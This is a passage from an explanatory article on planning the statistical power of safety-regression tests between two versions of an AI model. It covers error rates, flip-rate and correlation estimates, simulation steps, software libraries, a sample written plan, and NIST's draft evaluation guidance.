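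The main objection to a high α is that people stop responding to alarms when many are false. With α at 0.20 and power at 0.95, 54% of alarms in this example would be real, compared with 80% under the conventional values. If staff dismiss one alarm in six, the effective power falls from 95% to 79%, and the expected cost of errors rises to $27,500, compared with $22,000 under the conventional values.

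This seems a good reason to keep α low, but it doesn't justify low power. A developer who can afford more items can have both low α and high power. With α at 0.05 and power at 0.95, 83% of alarms would be real. The rest of the plan uses those values, which cost only $150 more than the cheapest row.

### Estimating the flip rate and the grouping

The calculation also requires the flip rate and ρ, the correlation between the differences on two items from the same template. A pilot can estimate both, but it has to be large, because 500 independent items would produce only about 20 flips. That count is compatible with a true flip rate between about 2.5% and 6%, and across that range the evaluation would need between 680 and 1,620 independent items.

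Estimates of ρ are no more precise. An estimate of 0.1 from 50 templates with ten items each could come from a true value between about 0.03 and 0.17, even if the differences were normally distributed. They aren't, because flips are rare and clustered, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Results from earlier pairs of versions are therefore worth keeping. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) used models' results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and GLUE, a language benchmark, to test how well past results predict the inputs to a power calculation. They could predict how often two models would agree on an item from the baseline model's accuracy and the difference in accuracy between the two models, with an R² of 0.97 on GLUE and 0.94 on SQuAD. They predicted the size of the next improvement much less well, with an R² of 0.69 on GLUE and 0.67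 on SQuAD.

The agreement rate is one minus the flip rate, so these results suggest that an evaluator can estimate the flip rate from past comparisons. But they concern the accuracy of models from 2020 and earlier, and failures on safety items may be less regular. Card and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed about as often on SQuAD's validation questions as on its test questions, with a correlation of 0.99. This supports using a separate set of development items as the pilot for a safety test, provided they come from the same pool as the test items and nobody has trained on them.

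### From the estimates to 206 templates

The developer's best guesses are a flip rate of 4% and a ρ of 0.1. A one-sided test with α = 0.05 and 95% power needs

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 1,080

independent shared items, compared with 620 for 80% power. With ten items per template, the design effect of 1.9 raises this to about 2,060 items in 206 templates.

Since both inputs are guesses, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with others. The table shows the number of templates needed.

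| Flip rate | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 157 | 206 | 304 |
| 6% | 236 | 309 | 455 |

A flip rate of 6% instead of 4% raises the number of templates needed by half, to 309. The flip rate can't exceed 6% at these failure rates, but they don't set a similarly useful limit on ρ.

If the developer runs 206 templates and the flip rate turns out to be 6%, power is 85% instead of 95%. If ρ is also 0.2, power is 72%. A plan that aimed for only 80% power, with 118 templates, would have 51% in that case. Aiming for higher power therefore also leaves a margin for wrong guesses about the flip rate and ρ.

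If the budget covers only 100 templates, the smallest regression the developer could detect with 95% power is about 3.3 points, assuming that a larger regression adds only flips from safe to unsafe.

### Checking the number by simulation

*Power Analysis* explains that researchers often simulate power because their designs rarely fit the assumptions behind the formulas. They generate many datasets with a known regression, run the planned test on each, and count how often it detects the regression. Card and colleagues give a general version of the procedure. The steps for the plan above are as follows.

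1. Set 206 templates, ten items per template, a 3% chance of a flip to unsafe and a 1% chance of a flip to safe.
2. For each template, draw one "template result": +1 with probability 0.03, −1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise 0.
3. For each item in the template, copy the template result with probability √0.1, or 0.316. Otherwise, draw a fresh result with the same three probabilities.
4. Average the ten results in each template. Divide the mean of the 206 averages by their standard deviation and multiply by √206 to get t.
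5. Record a detection if t is above 1.652, the one-sided 5% critical value for 205 degrees of freedom.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 10,000 times. The share of detections is the power.
7. Run the whole program again with both flip probabilities at 2%. The share of detections is now the false-alarm rate, which should be about 5%.

The copying in step 3 makes items from the same template correlated. Two such items are related only if both copy the template result, which happens with probability 0.316², or 0.1, so their correlation is 0.1. With 10,000 repetitions, a power estimate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

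Programming mistakes are easy to make, so the first run should use a case with a known answer. With no copying and 620 templates of one item each, the program should return a power of about 80%.

The full plan has about 82 expected flips and equal-sized templates, so the simulation should come close to the formula's 95%. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the program. The simulation is more trustworthy than the formula when the evaluator expects few flips or has few templates, when templates differ in size, or when graded scores are mostly zero. It is also the only practical way to check a plan that combines several features, such as a retest, an early look and a grader with known error rates.

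A simulation's result still depends on the assumed pattern of failures. Suppose all ten items flip to unsafe in 2% of templates, while 1% of other items flip in each direction. The overall rise is again about 2 points, but ρ is now about 0.5, and the plan's power drops to roughly 65%. An evaluator should therefore try several patterns. The program can draw whole templates with replacement from any old results, then change enough safe results to unsafe to create the regression.

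### Software and its assumptions

Standard statistical software includes both noncentral distributions. In R, the functions `pt` and `pchisq` accept a noncentrality parameter called `ncp`, and Python's SciPy library has `nct` and `ncx2`. For example, `pt(1.655, 155, 2.498, lower.tail = FALSE)` returns the 80% power of the 156-item graded test from the section on the noncentral t. These functions only calculate an area under a curve, so the user has to work out the noncentrality parameter and judge whether the curve fits the data. The R package *pwrss* (Bulus and Jentschke, 2026) calculates power, sample sizes and detectable effects.

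Two newer tools are meant for comparing AI models. One, described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), is a Python library that reads a table of item-by-item results. The library's default power calculation uses the normal formula for two separate proportions, so a one-sided plan with 80% power would require 900 items per version instead of 620 items shared by both versions.

The library can also simulate power, using a setting for the share of items whose results are linked across the two models by shared difficulty. Chandrahas calls this a simplification and advises treating the result as indicative. The setting is also called ρ, but it differs from the ordinary correlation between the two versions' results and is unrelated to grouping into templates. If linked items share a single random draw, a flip rate of 4% corresponds to a setting of about 0.48 and an ordinary correlation of 0.33.

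evalci offers a sign-reversal test, McNemar's test and a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The sign-reversal test seems the better choice for ungrouped items, because with 25 or more flips evalci's McNemar test applies the continuity correction that Fagerland and colleagues advise against. The group bootstrap is more suitable for items built from templates.

*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, a Python library that simulates evaluations, estimates the minimum detectable effect and assesses whether reported gains are reliable. Simulation is more flexible than a formula, but the user still has to choose a realistic scenario.

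### Writing the plan down

The written plan for the example could look like this.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the new version, or hold it for investigation |
| Smallest regression that matters | A rise from 2% to 4% of items |
| Error rates | One-sided α of 0.05, power of 0.95 |
| Assumptions | Flip rate of 4%, ρ of 0.1 |
| Items | 206 templates of ten, answered by both versions, in random template order |
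| Grading | Automatic grader, then two people review every flagged response without knowing the version |
| Test | One-sided t test on the 206 template averages |
| Adjustment | After 100 templates, count flips without their direction, and extend to as many as 309 templates if there are too many |
| Report | The estimated rise, its upper limit, and the flips in each template |

The plan should also state whether a missing answer or a software crash counts as a failure, because it is tempting to change such rules after seeing the results. If a retest on new templates can overturn an alarm, the plan should allow for the loss of power. When each test has 95% power, a real regression triggers both about 90% of the time.

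If the grader misses 10% of unsafe responses in both versions, the plan needs about 240 templates instead of 206. Reviewing flagged responses can't correct these misses.

With α and β both at 5%, the regression test and a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin become nearly the same rule, so the developer doesn't need to argue afterwards about which should decide. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the regression test flags an observed rise of more than about 1 point, or 21 more flips to unsafe than to safe. If the observed rise is below 1 point, its upper confidence limit is below 2 points, and the new version also passes the non-inferiority test.

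A plan should also explain its number of items. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Improving Your Statistical Inferences*, covers several possible reasons, including a power calculation, limited resources and a rule of thumb, as well as the case of having no justification. Having the resources for only 100 templates is a legitimate reason, as long as the plan also states that those templates can detect a 3.3-point regression.

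### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, evaluators sometimes put the observed difference into the power formula to find out how much power the test had. Card and colleagues warn against this. The calculation adds nothing, because the answer depends only on the z that the evaluator already has:

"observed power" = P(Z > 1.645 − observed z)

A result exactly at the critical value always gives 50% power, and every non-significant result gives less, so the calculation makes every non-significant test look underpowered.

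In the previous section's example, 620 shared items produced 13 flips to unsafe and 12 to safe. The test had about 80% power to detect a 2-point rise, and its upper limit of 1.5 points was good evidence against a rise that large. The "observed power", calculated from the observed z of 0.2, is only 7%, which makes the test look far weaker than it was.

After the test, the developer can recalculate power for the Δ fixed in the plan, using the observed flip rate. If 6% of items flip in the 206-template test, for instance, the developer should report that the test had 85% power to detect a 2-point rise. But a confidence interval for the difference is usually more useful.

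### Exaggerated effects in small tests

A significant result from a small test tends to overstate the regression. With few items, only a large observed difference reaches significance, so significant results tend to come from tests in which chance made the regression look worse than it was.

If an evaluator runs only 200 shared items in the running example and uses the exact McNemar test, a result can be significant only if at least five more items flip to unsafe than to safe, a rise of 2.5 points. Every significant result therefore overstates the true 2-point rise. The test has about 26% power, and when it flags the regression, the observed rise averages about 3.7 points. With 620 items, that average falls to about 2.3 points.

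Card and colleagues found in 2020 that this was probably common in language research. On SST-2, a 1,821-item test in the GLUE benchmark, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points. By their estimate, only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power. Those models are now out of date, but the same selection happens in any small test.

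Card and colleagues also describe significant results in the wrong direction. A one-sided regression test can't produce these when there is a real regression, but in the 200-item test, the new version would still appear safer than the old one about 5% of the time, despite having twice its failure rate.

An alarm from a small test is still a reason to investigate, but the evaluator shouldn't use the observed rise to judge how serious the regression is or to plan the retest. If the true rise was 2 points, a retest planned around 3.7 points would be far too small. The retest should use the Δ from the original plan, and its result gives a fairer estimate of the regression's size.

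### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released draft guidance that covers some of this process. The draft, AI 800-2, is about automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

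According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's section on statistical analysis and uncertainty names two sources of variation that add together: the random sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. These are the answer luck and item luck described in the first section. The draft also states that prompt format and other conditions can add variation that the statistical analysis leaves out, and that evaluators should qualify the claims they make from their results.

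The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task in their study of 14 models, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. That is a good reason to repeat some items after a regression has appeared, but adding new templates usually helps more with detecting one.

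NIST took comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and doesn't appear to have finalized it by early December. NIST's list of the centre's announcements included no final version at that point, though this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the January draft. The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July builds on AI 800-2 and links to the initial public draft. It advises evaluators to choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against budget, and it leaves open whether using cheaper, less compute-intensive versions of evaluations is good practice.
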